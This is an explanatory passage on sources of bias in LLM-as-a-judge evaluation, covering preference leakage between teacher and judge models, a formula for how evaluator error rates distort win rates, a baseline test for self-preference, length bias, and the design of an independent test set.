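The gold evaluator can be too closely related to the model it checks. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models on text from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then used the same three models as judges. When GPT-4o and Gemini compared their students, each judge gave its own student a win rate averaging 24% to 28% above the mean of the two judges' win rates for that student. Between GPT-4o and Llama the effect was close to zero, so a relationship doesn't always cause bias. Even so, a gold evaluator that labelled the teacher's training data, or that comes from the same pretraining run, seems a poor choice for testing a student.

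A formula in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows how an evaluator's errors distort a win rate:

measured rate = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)·(1 − q₀)

θ is the true win rate, q₁ is the share of true wins that the evaluator recognises, and q₀ is the share of true losses that it recognises. With θ = 60%, q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 80%, the measured rate is 62%. Now suppose the evaluator shares the student's taste for long answers and recognises only 70% of the losses among the student's picks. The measured rate rises to 66%, and the student appears to be four points better than an equally good control. Estimating one pair of error rates and applying it to both models wouldn't correct this.

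A judge's mistakes on hard questions can also look like bias. Earlier studies found that judges often vote for their own wrong answers, and took this as self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, to serve as a baseline. On one set of general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 points more often than for other models' wrong answers. Across four earlier studies, only 51% of the findings remained statistically significant against this baseline, which accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference. Some of the bias was real, since Qwen2.5 72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 19 points on the same general-knowledge questions.

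Any test of a self-distilled judge needs this baseline if it includes answers from the judge's own base model. Length needs a similar check. If long, wrong answers are most common on hard questions, a student may choose them because it can't identify the right answer, rather than because they are long. The developer should therefore check how often it chooses equally wrong short answers to the same questions.

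The benchmark may share the teacher's bias. If the raters who labelled the training pairs and the test pairs all favoured longer responses, a student that exaggerates that preference can score higher because of it. A result from Huang and colleagues fits this concern. They trained one reward model on GPT-4's labels and another on labels from small programs written by a language model. On test pairs from the same dataset, which GPT-4 had presumably labelled too, the first model scored 97.2% and the second 92.2%. On RewardBench, the first scored 52.2% and the second 55.8%. Both RewardBench scores are close to chance, so the reversal is weak evidence.

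A safer test set would use pairs with answers of similar length and format, labelled by people who did not label the training data and who had time to check the facts. It could be much smaller than the training set but would need enough pairs to detect small differences. With 1,000 pairs and an accuracy near 80%, sampling error alone is about 1.3 percentage points, which is more than the gain in the invented example.
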